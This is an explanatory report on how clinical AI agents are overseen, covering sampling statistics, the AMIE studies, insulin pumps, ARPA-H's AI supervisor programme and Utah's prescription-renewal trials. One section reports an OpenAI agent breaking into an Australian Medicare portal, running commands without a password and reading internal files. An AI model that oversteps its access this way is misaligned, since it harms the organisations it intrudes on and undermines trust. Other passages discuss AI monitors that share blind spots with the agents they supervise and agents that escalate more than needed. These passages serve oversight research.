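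Limits work best against errors that somebody foresaw. They apply to every action at any speed and don't depend on anyone's attention. If the software blocks renewals longer than ninety days, no patient gets a year's supply by mistake. But a limit on the lisinopril dose doesn't protect a patient whose dose is normal and whose potassium is rising. It also doesn't help anyone discover the problem, because the renewal looks like any other permitted renewal in the log.

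A hard stop makes the agent halt and send the case to a clinician when it meets a listed sign, such as pregnancy or chest pain. It fails if the agent doesn't recognise the sign in the patient's own words, or if nobody reads the escalated case in time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of escalation from India, where ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers, passes questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This helps with those questions, but the midwives never see the ones that the chatbot answers confidently and wrongly.

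A delay prevents mistakes only if someone uses it to step in. If the agent holds each prescription renewal for four hours and tells the patient what it is about to send, the patient has time to mention a new medicine and a pharmacist has time to object. The wait does little harm when the tablets run out next week, but delaying an urgent message could be dangerous.

Live monitoring needs a clinician on duty whenever the agent works. The French health company Alan assigns every conversation with its chatbot, Mo, to a general practitioner, who must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. A patient could still act on a bad reply before the doctor reviews it. Vedadi and colleagues note that such arrangements can grow only as fast as the supply of clinicians.

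Retrospective review, in which people check decisions after they have taken effect, is more useful the sooner it happens. If a clinician finds a wrong prescription renewal the same afternoon, the pharmacy can probably cancel it before the patient collects the medicine. A review a week later can still help the next patient if someone corrects the cause of the error.

Automatic suspension stops the agent without waiting for a manager's decision, for example when pharmacists start rejecting twice as many renewals as usual. The hypothetical agent performs about 417 actions an hour, so a fault that managers notice at a weekly meeting could have affected up to 70,000 actions. The trigger has to rely on something that changes quickly, such as pharmacists' rejections, which arrive within a day, rather than hospital admissions for high potassium, which may come weeks later. Suspension also leaves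 thousands of tasks unfinished, a serious problem if the clinic has already cut the staff who used to do them.

A health system can combine these methods and relax them as evidence accumulates. Utah does this through three review phases in its trial of prescription renewals. How far to relax them depends partly on how much evidence of safety a clean record provides.

### What a sample of cases can show

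Suppose reviewers check 250 randomly chosen actions and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in n actions is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 percent confidence bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 250 actions, the bound is 1.19 percent. Dividing three by the number of actions is easier and gives nearly the same answer, 1.2 percent.

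For the hypothetical agent, a rate of 1.2 percent would mean about 120 serious errors a day. The true number may be far lower, but 250 clean cases are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean cases and 100 hours of review. Lowering it to 0.01 percent, or one serious error a day, takes about 30,000 clean cases and 1,000 hours.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error in the cases they check. If they missed two-thirds, as doctors did in Biro's simulation of AI-drafted replies, the bound for 250 cases with no serious errors found would rise to about 3.6 percent. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the agent's later work. The old bound no longer applies if a clinic starts with its simplest patients and then admits more complicated ones, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model.

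Once an agent is running, the clinic also needs to know whether routine sampling will expose a problem. If reviewers check a random 10 percent of actions, each bad decision has a 90 percent chance of going unreviewed, so the chance that they review at least one of k bad decisions is 1 − 0.9^k.

| Bad decisions | Chance that a 10% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 22 | 90% |

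If there are 22 bad decisions, the sample will contain about two of them on average, and the other twenty or so will stand unless someone looks for them. If reviewers also miss two-thirds of the errors in the sample, the chance of catching at least one of the 22 falls from 90 to 53 percent.

On the same figures, a rare fault can last for weeks. If the agent mishandles an unusual drug combination for one patient a day, a 10 percent sample has about an even chance of including a case within a week. The chance reaches 90 percent after 22 days, and by then 22 patients have had the wrong treatment.

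In the invented health system, reviewing a 10 percent sample would take 33 hours a day, or about four clinicians. They could use their time better by concentrating on the most dangerous actions. If 300 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible or involve high-risk drugs, clinicians could check all 300 before they take effect, which would take ten hours, and then sample 2 percent of the rest in another six and a half. This would require two clinicians instead of four, but it would weaken the check on the actions that seemed safe, where the chance of sampling at least one of 22 bad decisions would drop to 36 percent.

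### Physician review after an AI interview

Two studies of AMIE, Google's experimental AI system for medical conversations, tested different ways for physicians to supervise it. In the 2025 study, Vedadi and colleagues let AMIE interview patients but barred it from giving a diagnosis or personal treatment advice. After each interview, it wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician could edit both, then either send the message or arrange a follow-up. The physician reviewed the case afterwards, so nobody had to follow the interview as it happened.

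In this randomised crossover trial, actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with AMIE, an early-career primary care doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers worked under the same restrictions as AMIE. Experienced primary care doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and other physicians judged the results.

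The reviewing doctors accepted AMIE's message in 93.3 percent of scenarios, with or without edits. Their reviews took about 40 percent less time than doctors had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study. Independent physicians rated the overall quality of the combined work favourably in 68.3 percent of AMIE's cases, compared with 43.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35.0 percent for the doctors.

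The evidence that the review itself helped is much weaker. In 93.3 percent of AMIE's scenarios, the reviewing doctor's edits did not improve the diagnosis, and in 21.7 percent they made it worse. Independent physicians considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases, mostly because they thought the reviewer had not edited the notes properly. Review can therefore be poor even when the acceptance rate is above 90 percent.

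In the reviewers' defense, they consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up and often added advice to seek more urgent care. Some of their edits shortened long notes or prepared them for billing, which would not make a diagnosis more accurate. In interviews, they complained that the system gave them too little opportunity to contact the patient directly, so the experiment may have underestimated what a doctor who could call the patient would add.

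This arrangement shifts the timing of the doctor's work more than it reduces the amount. If supervising a consultation takes 40 percent less time than conducting one, six doctors can supervise the consultations that ten would otherwise conduct. But each new patient still needs a doctor's attention, so the method cannot keep up with an agent that takes thousands of actions a day. The human interviewers in the study were also not used to withholding advice, so the comparison favors AMIE more than a comparison with ordinary practice would.

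*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE in a real clinic, with much closer supervision. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults at a primary care practice in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and, unlike in the earlier study, told patients about possible diagnoses before they saw their own clinician. A physician watched every conversation through a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient might harm themselves or others, became very distressed by the AI, faced possible clinical harm, or asked to end the session.

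The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations. By the formula above, the upper bound on the rate of stops is about 3 percent for similar patients. The rate could be higher in a wider population, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded patients who could not use English or lacked a computer. The study also had no comparison group.

On three occasions, a supervisor spoke to the patient about the content. One asked further questions to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. Without a live supervisor, the patient might have waited several days for a clinician to raise the same point.

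The clinician at the later appointment was a less dependable safeguard than the study design suggests. The research team sent the clinician AMIE's transcript and summary before each appointment, but in 16 of 60 completed surveys (27 percent), the clinician reported having no chance to read them. The surveys covered only 61 percent of appointments, so the true share is uncertain. Staff had to store and email the transcripts by hand, a problem that a better connection between computer systems could fix.

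The clinic study also shows that limits set in advance can fail. Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients with known pregnancy or a mental health complaint, but two of the 114 patients who started a conversation turned out to meet one of these exclusions. The reason they had given for the appointment differed from what they wanted to discuss, so a filter that relied on the booking alone would have let both continue.

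AMIE performed well medically for an interview without a physical examination. Its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 88 of 98 cases, although its first choice was right in only 55. Physicians who judged treatment plans without knowing their source found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The study supports further trials of AMIE under supervision. It doesn't show how safe the conversations would be without a supervisor, and assigning a physician to watch every chat would use more medical staff than it saved.

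### Insulin delivery within preset bounds

Automated insulin delivery is a much older and better-tested example of a machine that treats patients without someone approving each decision. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it. The clinician and patient choose settings in advance, and the device adjusts the dose within its limits. Users of hybrid systems still have to tell the device about meals, which fully closed-loop systems don't require.

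Trials usually measure time in range, the share of the day in which glucose stays within a target range, commonly 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* summarises a trial by Wadwa and colleagues (2023) that randomised 102 children aged two to under six to a hybrid system or standard care. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 56.7 to 69.3 percent with the automated system and from 54.9 to 55.9 percent with standard care. The adjusted difference was 12.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 9.5 to 15.3), or about three more hours in range each day.

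*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial in which 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis used a fully closed-loop system and conventional treatment for 20 days each. Time in range was 52.8 percent with the automated system and 37.7 percent with conventional treatment, and time with low glucose was slightly lower with the automated system. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials covering 786 people and found a gain of about 22 percentage points in time at normal glucose levels, or more than five hours a day.

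These results make it hard to argue that safe treatment always requires a person to approve each act. Nobody could approve an insulin dose every few minutes, and the patients did better because the device could act without approval. However, the trials did not compare different forms of oversight, so they do not show how much of the benefit came from the preset limits and how much from the algorithm.

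An insulin delivery device also has advantages that most clinical agents lack. It controls one drug, and its sensor measures the effect repeatedly. If glucose falls, the device can reduce the insulin, and a patient who notices can eat sugar. An agent that renews lisinopril gets no such signal. It may rely on an outdated medication list, and the patient's potassium could rise for months before anyone orders a blood test. A clinic that wants to give the agent similar freedom would have to create some of this feedback, for example by allowing renewals only for patients with a recent potassium result and a date for the next test.

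The dialysis trial had one episode of severe low glucose during the automated period, while the algorithm was not operating. This is a useful warning about automatic suspension, although a single episode doesn't establish a cause. Patients still need treatment after the machine stops, and someone has to know that they are now responsible for providing it.

### AI systems that supervise other AI systems

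Another AI system could check all 10,000 of the invented agent's actions without getting tired. Vedadi and colleagues used a small version of this method in the 2025 AMIE study. A separate guardrail agent checked each reply for personal medical advice before it reached the patient and, if necessary, rewrote it in at most three attempts. AMIE stayed within its restrictions in 90.0 percent of the consultations, compared with 71.7 percent for the early-career doctors. Even people found the rule hard to apply. Three human raters agreed on what counted as advice in only 80 percent of the turns in a set of older conversations.

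ADVOCATE, a programme of the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), aims to produce an AI agent that manages heart disease around the clock, including changing prescriptions, and a second agent that supervises it. The programme selected its teams in September 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*). It will last four years and cost $62.7 million, with up to $33.7 million in the first year.

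According to ARPA-H, three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, are developing the heart agent, initially for patients with heart failure. Updoc's design checks every proposed action against rules written by clinicians before the agent can carry it out. Stanford University is building the supervisor in three stages, each needing more computing power than the last. The first stage filters out unusual cases, the second applies rules, and the third uses an auditing agent that researches individual claims and gives reasons people can inspect. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, will test the agents in clinical settings, and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University will evaluate them independently.

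The heart agent's developers must apply for authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration within 24 months of receiving their contracts, so an application may not come until 2028. ADVOCATE has no published clinical results yet. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reported that Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, considers the supervisor the harder part.

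ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the January call for proposals, requires the supervisor to assess the risk and uncertainty of each output, then either let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the heart agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor should stop it and move it into a safe mode. The stated goal is to stop having clinicians approve AI outputs before treatment. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to judge the heart agent's accuracy correctly more than 85 percent of the time in the first phase and more than 95 percent in the second. The heart agent's rate of serious errors must stay below 5 percent in the first phase and below 3 percent in the second.

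Suppose that, in the invented health system, 3 percent of the agent's 10,000 daily actions contain a serious error, and that the supervisor correctly judges 95 percent of both good and bad actions. It would catch 285 of the 300 errors and miss 15. It would also flag 485 good actions by mistake, so clinicians would have 770 actions to review each day. At two minutes each, this would occupy just over three clinicians, instead of the 42 needed to review every action. The clinicians would still have to recognise which flagged actions were wrong.

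This calculation assumes the supervisor is equally good at spotting every kind of error, but two AI systems trained on similar text may miss the same kinds. Suppose half of the 300 errors come from a knowledge gap both systems share. The supervisor would miss all 150 of those and a few of the others, so about 158 errors would reach patients every day. Yet its overall accuracy would fall only from 95 to about 93.6 percent, because most actions are correct anyway. A supervisor that approved everything would be right 97 percent of the time while catching no errors. An accuracy target is therefore not much use unless evaluators separately measure the share of serious errors the supervisor misses.

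ARPA-H anticipated part of this objection. It requires the two agents to be developed and trained independently, even if one team proposes to build both, and warns about "AI sycophancy", the tendency of AI systems to agree too readily. But it rules out building a new foundation model (the large general-purpose model beneath a specialised system) for either agent, so both must start from existing models and could start from the same one. They also learn from the same health systems' records. In the AMIE study, the interviewing agent and the guardrail agent both ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

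Separate models would not solve the problem if they relied on the same incomplete information. If a patient takes a potassium supplement bought at a supermarket and the record doesn't mention it, two excellent AI systems could both approve the lisinopril renewal. Human reviewers have the same weakness. Calling the patient or checking a pharmacy's records would make a supervisor's review more independent than switching to a different brand of model would.

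AI supervision is still useful despite this objection. Even in the example with shared blind spots, the supervisor prevents nearly half of the serious errors. Fixed rules like those Updoc plans can also catch some errors that language models overlook, if someone has thought to write the relevant rule. Clinicians should still review a random sample of the actions the supervisor approved, because they can't learn what it missed from the cases it flags. If they find no serious errors in 250 approved actions, the upper bound on the serious error rate among approved actions is again 1.2 percent.

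Supervision by AI may also become harder as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in tests at the UK AI Security Institute, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent did not treat patients, but the case shows that an agent's action can go unnoticed for a long time and that the affected organisation may find out even later.

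Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without its public models' usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent turned to the Medicare portal early on June 19, Australian time. It got the server to carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

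OpenAI's security team discovered the breach through a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by August 12. The company did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until September 10, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

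When the government made the breach public in September, Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

At least 29 of the 83 days passed after OpenAI had documented the breach, so faster detection alone would not have solved the problem. A hospital that uses an outside company's agent faces the same risk if the company finds an error in its logs but only the hospital can contact the patients. The hospital and the company should agree in advance on how quickly the company must report such an error and on a hospital contact who is on duty day and night.

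## Utah's trial of prescription renewal by AI

On January 6, 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI agent made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. At first, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, physicians review renewals after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually they check only a sample. The task therefore starts at level A2 and moves to A3. Utah has published the contract, its correspondence with critics and some results, so outsiders can examine the evidence the state would use to relax oversight.

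A 2024 state law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can test an AI product. For this trial, the state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for authorising renewals without a licence, or against physicians whose only involvement is having their names on the renewals. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

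### What the agent may renew

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. It lets the agent renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. The list includes vitamins, birth control, antidepressants, diabetes drugs, several blood thinners and lisinopril. The agent may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid.

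A patient who wants a renewal opens a free account, is told that the service uses AI, consents to take part, and proves their identity through an outside verification company. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and queries Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

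Next, the agent interviews the patient. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether the patient has noticed side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. A patient on lisinopril may mention a potassium supplement, but cannot report a rise in potassium that causes no symptoms. A record of dispensed drugs would not show the rise either, because it contains no laboratory results.

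The agent must escalate a case that falls outside its guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and may send it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong.

### Three phases, and two conflicting accounts of them

In phase one, licensed physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives anything. In phase two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact. In phase three, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter, and assess the whole system once a year.

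Medical Economics (2026) reported phase one as 250 renewal decisions in each drug class, but the signed contract sets the number in patients. The contract's count applies unless the Office's director has since amended the protocol in writing, as the contract allows.

Requiring physicians to review 250 decisions in each drug class would have been a better safeguard than requiring reviews for 250 patients in total. The drug list has nine classes, so physicians would have reviewed 2,250 decisions before phase two. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, phase one averages little more than one patient per drug and could end with hardly any blood thinner renewals reviewed.

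Accounts of phase two also differ. About seven months into the trial, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample 10 percent of cases in that phase. But the contract requires a review of every decision, and state officials wrote in April 2026 that clinicians must review each prescription soon after it goes out. The 10 percent figure probably applies to phase three.

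Officials wrote in the same letter that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety", as well as reach 250 patients, before phase two can start. The contract lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no minimum score for the agent.

In the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the senator who sponsored the 2024 law said that automation would support human judgment rather than replace it. This is a fair description of phase one, but in phase three at least 90 percent of renewals would happen without a physician looking at them.

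### Objections from physicians and researchers

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, published an early critique in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She credited the trial with meaningful safeguards, but noted little evidence of the system's performance before its launch and no plan for an independent evaluation or publication of Doctronic's own findings. The company's terms of service disclaimed liability for errors. She also warned that patients could lose a useful point of contact with physicians, who use expiring prescriptions as an occasion to bring them in and check on other health problems.

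The contract supports her point about the evidence. Doctronic's proposal relies on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the agent's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. The company's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study. More importantly, the study did not test prescription renewal. An agent's ability to treat a new sore throat is weak evidence that it will notice when a blood pressure tablet no longer suits someone with failing kidneys.

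On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the drug's dose, side effects, interactions and benefit, and that patients who skip this step may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) dates the launch to mid-December 2025, several weeks before the public announcement.

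The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI* (2026), officials argued mainly that a physician still reviewed every refill, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the Office receives monthly reports and can cancel the trial at any time. They also reminded the Board that its role is advisory, and invited it to examine the agreement rates with them. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, Doctronic also stressed physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase.

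This reply is weak because a physician's approval does not establish that a renewal is safe, as Biro's simulation of AI-drafted replies showed. It also addresses phase one, whereas the Board's worry about refills without reassessment applies mostly to phases two and three. In a letter to the Board's chair, the American College of Physicians acknowledged the current physician review but opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected in May that under such designs, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

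The Board's argument is strongest as an account of what a renewal should involve, but many renewals fall short of that. State officials note that covering clinicians often work through queues of refill requests with little review of recent tests or symptoms. An agent that asks every patient eight sets of questions may well be more thorough than a tired doctor clearing a queue. Whether it is also safer depends on what it can find out, which became the next subject of dispute.

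### Access to health records

In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record from their usual clinic. The office accepted that these records contain much that Surescripts lacks, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, recorded drug reactions and hospital discharge notes.

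They set out three options:

- Under a hard requirement, the agent could renew a drug only if Doctronic retrieved the record or the patient had a free telehealth appointment with one of its clinicians.
- Under a soft requirement, Doctronic would recommend one of these steps on the patient's first or second visit and record the reason if the patient declined.
- Under the status quo, nothing would change.

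The Office recommended the soft requirement. It cited an estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and argued that a hard requirement could exclude the people the trial might help most. It also argued that other ways of getting a refill often do not involve a full record either. For example, a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed.

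Officials acknowledged that this comparison is limited, because a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. They also conceded that a patient's history matters most in long-term disease, which is what Doctronic's agent handles. An emergency refill is meant to be temporary, while the agent can issue a 90-day supply more than once.

The Office's case against the hard requirement depends heavily on its claim that the drug list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so mandatory records would add little safety. But the list includes lisinopril, spironolactone, metformin and levothyroxine, and doctors ordinarily order periodic blood tests for patients on all four. Earlier in the same memorandum, officials name metformin as a drug for which kidney tests matter. Lisinopril and spironolactone can both raise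 potassium, and a patient taking both could renew them without anyone at Doctronic seeing a potassium result. A hard requirement could therefore add more safety than the Office assumed, though the soft requirement may still be right, since many patients may agree to share their records.

The memorandum also proposes stricter rules for particular drugs:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.
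- Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the agent should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" should send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and two reviews a year after that.
- The agent should never renew a short course of steroids on its own, and long-term prednisone should require regular physician visits.
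- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, Doctronic should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

These hard stops are sensible, but they cover the list unevenly. Ticagrelor also reduces clotting, and the diuretics hydrochlorothiazide, furosemide and torsemide can disturb the body's salts too, yet the memorandum has no matching rules for them. The Office seems to have proposed rules for the drugs that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had criticised by name. In the same document, it proposed that Doctronic delete its disclaimer of malpractice liability.

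Utah officials later told the Medical Licensing Board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that the trial had better record requirements, revised terms and one fewer drug. They did not name the drug, but it was presumably flecainide. Fierce Healthcare reported that the list had 191 drugs, which is consistent with the removal of one.

The Office also weighed the harm to people who go without their medicine, citing an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. A renewal agent could prevent only some of these deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but that share includes people who cannot afford the drug, and faster renewals would not help them.

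### The first results

In May 2026, the state released results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains how the physicians judged both groups of cases. The table shows the percentages as cases per 100 requests.

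| Agent's decision | Physician's first judgement | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 66 |
| Renew | More information needed | 6 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Escalation overcautious | 9 |

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which a reviewing clinician reaches the same decision as the AI system, was 91 percent for recommended renewals and 69 percent for escalations. Across both groups, the first physician agreed with the agent in about 85 percent of cases. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of recommended renewals.

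Reporting the two groups separately was a good decision, because a wrong renewal can injure someone, while an unnecessary escalation only takes some of a physician's time. The errors were also more often unnecessary escalations, and the Office called such overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind these percentages, but Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The trial was still in phase one, which covers 250 patients, so the number of cases was probably in the low hundreds at most, although some patients renewed two or three drugs. If the 91 percent came from 100 recommended renewals, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 84 to 95 percent. A rare but dangerous error could easily be absent from a sample of that size.

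### Why agreement is weak evidence of safety

The reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, which needs good results to reach phase two. This could bias even honest reviewers, because a renewal with an old potassium result is a judgement call, and people tend to make judgement calls in their employer's favour. The contract also doesn't require physicians to decide before they see the agent's answer, so anchoring could raise the agreement rate further.

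They also judged each renewal on the information that the agent had gathered, so they lacked anything it had missed. The agreement rate is therefore a better test of the agent's reasoning than of its interview, where many of the dangerous omissions would occur.

Another problem with the 97 percent figure is that the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Suppose the second physicians had instead reviewed every recommended renewal and also approved 91 percent. If at least one of the two physicians still approved 97 percent, both would have approved only 85 percent (91 + 91 − 97). A cautious regulator would want to know about the other 15 percent, since at least one physician would have questioned each of them.

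State officials told the Board that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable benchmark, because nobody should expect an agent to agree with doctors more often than doctors agree among themselves. But second opinions on only the disputed cases cannot show that the agent meets it. The agent may also repeat one mistake for every patient with the same combination of drugs, whereas two doctors who disagree about a refill draw on separate training and experience.

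Even perfect agreement would show only that physicians would have made the same decision. Whether it was right depends on what happened to the patient, which the trial has limited means of finding out. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes it learns of, but if a patient goes to hospital with high potassium two months after a renewal, the hospital may not know that Doctronic was involved.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that the cases in which physicians disagreed with the agent carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. Scoring disagreements by risk is more informative than counting them, but it still doesn't capture errors that both the agent and the physician missed. The Office had only anecdotal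 evidence of benefits, such as round-the-clock availability and help in several languages. In a separate red-team report, outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses under hostile use, though the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

The results could also go out of date quickly. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after learning which escalations physicians considered overcautious. The Office was in less of a hurry to reduce overcaution. If Doctronic tunes the agent, the 91 percent figure will describe an older, more cautious version, and for a while physicians would again need to review the new version's decisions before each renewal.

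A better test would use physicians whom Doctronic does not pay. They would see the patient's full record, question some patients themselves, and decide before seeing the agent's answer. Evaluators would then track the patients' laboratory results and hospital admissions. The state has started an independent evaluation, which addresses one of Mello's main criticisms, and it has appointed her to its healthcare AI advisory group. The slides describe the evaluation only as third-party validation of the reported data. If the evaluators only confirm that Doctronic counted its physicians' approvals correctly, most of these problems will remain.

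### Legion Health and numerical pass marks

Utah later approved a second renewal agent, from Legion Health, for psychiatric drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. The Utah Department of Commerce describes this trial as narrower than Doctronic's. Legion's agent may not renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the case to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect, or if the patient asks for a person. Doctronic's contract describes the triggers for an automatic handoff in more general terms.

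Legion's agent must also reach a set agreement rate before it can move on.

| Stage | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physician review before issue | First 250 patients, no set agreement rate | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement |
| Review of every decision after issue | Next 1,000 patients, no set agreement rate | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement |
| Continuing review | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

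Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. If a physician's request for more information counts as a disagreement, Doctronic's published results would exceed the first limit on either the 91 or the 97 percent figure. Doctronic's list also includes SSRIs, such as sertraline, so both companies may renew the same kind of drug in Utah, but only Legion has to meet a numerical standard.

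Because the contract sets the threshold as a number, the company and the state cannot lower the standard after seeing the results, and outsiders can tell whether the agent has passed. But a fixed rate counts all disagreements equally. An agent could pass after failing to escalate four suicidal patients, yet fail because of five trivial disagreements about whether to supply 60 or 90 days. The threshold also puts pressure on reviewers not to raise a fifth objection, because that would hold the company back. And, as with ARPA-H's accuracy target, an agent that approved everyone could pass if nearly all the applicants were stable. The state would do better to add a rule that any serious error stops the trial until someone has explained it.

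### New trials and an expired term

In early October 2026, Utah added three more trials, which cover first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review of each case, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's effort (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

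In the acne trial, which goes furthest, Nolla Health's agent writes initial prescriptions, with three stages of physician review and a price that starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The agent diagnoses the patient and chooses the drug, which a clinician has already done in the case of a renewal, so there is no earlier diagnosis to check the agent's against. The risk also depends on the drug. Benzoyl peroxide cream can irritate the skin, while isotretinoin, a capsule for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects.

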